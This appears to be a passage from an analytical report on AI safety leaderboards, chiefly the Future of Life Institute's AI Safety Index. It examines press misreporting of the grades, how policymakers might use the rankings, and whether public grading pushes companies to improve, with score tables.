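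| MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East | Letters and scores for four | Seven companies, two wrong | Names the seven experts, six categories | No | Mistral's objection |
| eWeek | Scores for the top three, letters for four | Top three | Seven experts, 37 indicators, averaging | No | Not a certification or audit, evidence ended on June 3 |
| Krishan | Letters for seven | First place | Seven experts, 37 indicators | No | A warning against blaming open models or particular countries |

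All five news reports explain that a panel of experts made the judgments, but none mentions that the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators or that the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The reporters may not have known. Both facts are on the index's web page but not in the institute's two-page summary, the document a busy journalist is most likely to read. Adding a sentence to the summary might be enough to get this information into some news reports.

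In the most obvious error, AFP swapped the ranks of two Chinese companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth. The story contradicts itself, because it also places xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gave the same wrong ranks in nearly the same words, a few paragraphs after reporting DeepSeek's F and its score of 0.47. A reader who noticed the score could have caught the mistake, so printing scores next to ranks helps readers spot copying errors as well as judge how far apart companies are.

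Letter grades gave reporters a simple way to describe the whole industry. eWeek, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, in *Ningún laboratorio de IA pasa de un C+* (2026), all ran headlines saying that no company did better than a C+. A table of ranks alone could not have produced those headlines. But they depend on a rounding rule, since Anthropic would have received a B- if the institute had rounded to the nearest letter value.

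Letter grades can also hide a gap between scores or exaggerate a small change. TIC's en la Web reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tied with a C, although OpenAI was 0.27 points ahead. Enterprise DNA, writing for businesses, said OpenAI had slipped from a C+, though its score had barely changed.

Some reports led with a finding that doesn't depend on the ranking. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) and Axios both opened with the companies' retreat from earlier safety measures. This is arguably more useful than the ranking because it describes a change in what companies have promised, which readers can check against the companies' own policies without trusting anyone's grades.

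A harder problem arises when coverage treats a grade for a company's practices as a measure of its products' safety. TIC's en la Web presented the grade as the safety rating of the company to which readers send their customers' data. User privacy is only a small part of the index, so a company could handle customer data well and still get a poor grade, or the reverse. eWeek avoided this mistake by describing the index as more useful for judging how a supplier is governed than for ranking products. It advised buyers to request current test results and incident-response procedures.

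Coverage of the December 2025 edition was even less accurate. Creative Collaboration's *AI safety experts say most models are failing* (2025) treated an index that grades companies as if it graded models. "Failing" was also wrong for the overall grades, since the lowest was a D-.

The makers of an index can encourage such slips. The Future of Life Institute writes on its web page that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", although the index mostly measures safety practices. It also writes in its summary that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, which is true but suggests that at least one company earned that grade. The highest grade on the scorecard is a D+. Krishan repeated the C-, while eWeek gave the actual grades. Leaderboard makers who want accurate coverage should check their summary against their table, since reporters may copy either.

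### Policymakers

Officials can use evidence about which models are dangerous, and European law creates a particular need for it. According to Emmerson and colleagues, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate those models, including through adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks. But the Act doesn't specify which tests provide meaningful evidence.

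A safety leaderboard could help fill this gap by showing which tests exist and how models perform on them. The ranks would be less useful, because each company has to deal with its own model's risks whether or not a competitor's are worse. A policy researcher similarly told Hardy and colleagues that policy requires understanding what a system can do in absolute terms. The Systemic Risk Index follows the EU's code of practice, but its makers don't intend it to certify that anyone complies with the law.

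Some of the US government's strongest interventions of 2026 affected the companies at the top of the AI Safety Index. AFP reported that by June 12 the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds, and that it lifted the ban on June 30. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a similar government request that OpenAI limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. An earlier directive had covered Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concern about their skill at cyberattacks.

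The same two companies did best in FAR.AI's tests, so an official who relied on either table would probably have started with other companies. The tables could still be right, because a careful company can build a model that would be very dangerous in the wrong hands. Officials who worry about that need to know what the model can do. According to these accounts, the government's reasons concerned capabilities and security, not the companies' ranks.

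A dispute over military purchasing also shows that some buyers may not want what a safety index rewards. Krishan reports that in February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. Two months earlier, the company had ranked first in the index for its safety practices.

Safety grades appear in policy discussions. For example, an article from the United Nations University repeats results from the institute's 2024 index, including Anthropic's C+ and Meta's F for risk assessment, and relays its call for independent oversight. The article shows that someone writing about policy found the grades useful as illustrations, but neither it nor the American cases show that the grades changed a law, a purchase or an official evaluation.

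If officials consult safety leaderboards, the design could affect their decisions. In a Swedish trial, health-care decision-makers recommended action about twice as often when they saw hospital results in league tables as when they saw them in funnel plots.

### Rankings as pressure on companies

Even if no official uses a safety ranking, it could still influence companies by making them want a better grade. The AI Safety Index explicitly aims to do this. The Future of Life Institute argues that competition may reward profit over safety, and that making companies' practices visible and comparable creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

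Research on governments suggests that public grades can change the behavior of those graded. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons studied the US State Department's annual report that grades countries on their efforts against human trafficking. Countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking when the report covered them, and also when it placed them on a watch list. But the United States can withhold some kinds of aid from the countries with the worst grade, while the institute that publishes the AI Safety Index has no such power over companies. Passing a law is also a single, visible step, whereas a company that wants a better overall grade in the index is judged on 37 indicators and doesn't know how the reviewers weight them.

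Companies show some signs of paying attention. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the index was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and noted that more than half of them had answered the latest survey. However, Tegmark has an interest in the index's success, and participation has not grown recently. Five of eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card* (2025). Five of nine answered in July 2026.

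The scores provide a rough test. If bad publicity pushed companies to improve, the lowest-ranked should have the most to gain from doing so. These are the average scores of the eight companies in both editions, with changes calculated before rounding:

| Group | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight companies | 1.56 | 1.39 | −0.16 |
| Top three in December | 2.35 | 2.32 | −0.04 |
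| Other five | 1.08 | 0.84 | −0.24 |
| Five that answered the July survey | 1.86 | 1.83 | −0.03 |
| Three that did not | 1.06 | 0.66 | −0.39 |

Only Meta improved. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described a growing divide between the top three companies and the rest, and by July 2026 the gap between their averages had widened from 1.28 to 1.48 points. DeepSeek received an F in July 2025, a D in December 2025 and another F in July 2026, which doesn't look like steady progress under pressure.

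Grades fell far more for companies that didn't answer the survey than for those that did. Companies that care about the index may both answer its questions and try to keep their grades up. Or reviewers may have had less favorable evidence about the companies that didn't answer, whose practices may not have changed. Readers can't tell from the grades which explanation is right.

Falling scores do not prove that pressure from the index failed. The panel and the indicators changed between editions, and reviewers may expect more as models become more powerful. The companies might also have done worse without an index. Testing this would require comparing them with similar companies that nobody graded, but the index covers most of the leading developers.

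The July edition reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Sabina Nong, who led the institute's collection of evidence, told Krishan that an earlier version of Anthropic's policy promised a pause once a model crossed certain thresholds, but that under the newest version the company would consider one only if its competitors did the same.

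These four companies hold the top four places, and none of their scores fell by much. A ranking puts little pressure on companies that retreat together, because none of them falls behind the others. Absolute grades should fall when companies retreat together, but here the pause commitments were only part of a much broader score. The index drew public attention to the broken promises mainly through its written findings. A separate line showing whether each company kept, weakened or dropped its pause commitment would make the retreat visible in the table.

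When a company did improve, causes other than the index are often just as plausible. In its coverage of the December edition, Fortune cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. That may have been a response to the index, whose criteria include such policies. But the Future of Life Institute itself notes that OpenAI, the only company to have published its full policy by July 2025, did so after journalists revealed the policy's highly restrictive non-disparagement clauses. Several companies also published or expanded their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, and any that were preparing for the new laws would have done much the same without a grade.

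Companies can also respond to a bad grade by disputing the measure. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, since an index of company practices gives little credit for safeguards that customers build. But Mistral also scored lowest on the Systemic Risk Index, which tests models directly, and it didn't answer the institute's survey. Even Tegmark doesn't expect reputation to be enough. In the interview with Krishan, he described people in AI companies as trapped in a race and called for binding safety standards that apply to everyone.

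The institute could test the effect of its index more directly. It could write its recommendations for each company as usual, publish a random half of them, and hold back the rest until the next edition. If companies carried out the published recommendations more often than the unpublished ones, publication would be the likely reason. If companies would adopt 10% of recommendations without publicity and 30% with it, detecting that difference reliably would take about 60 recommendations in each group. With 30 recommendations per edition and two editions a year, the test would take two years. Companies would have to wait six months for half of the advice, so the institute would need to exclude anything urgent from the test.
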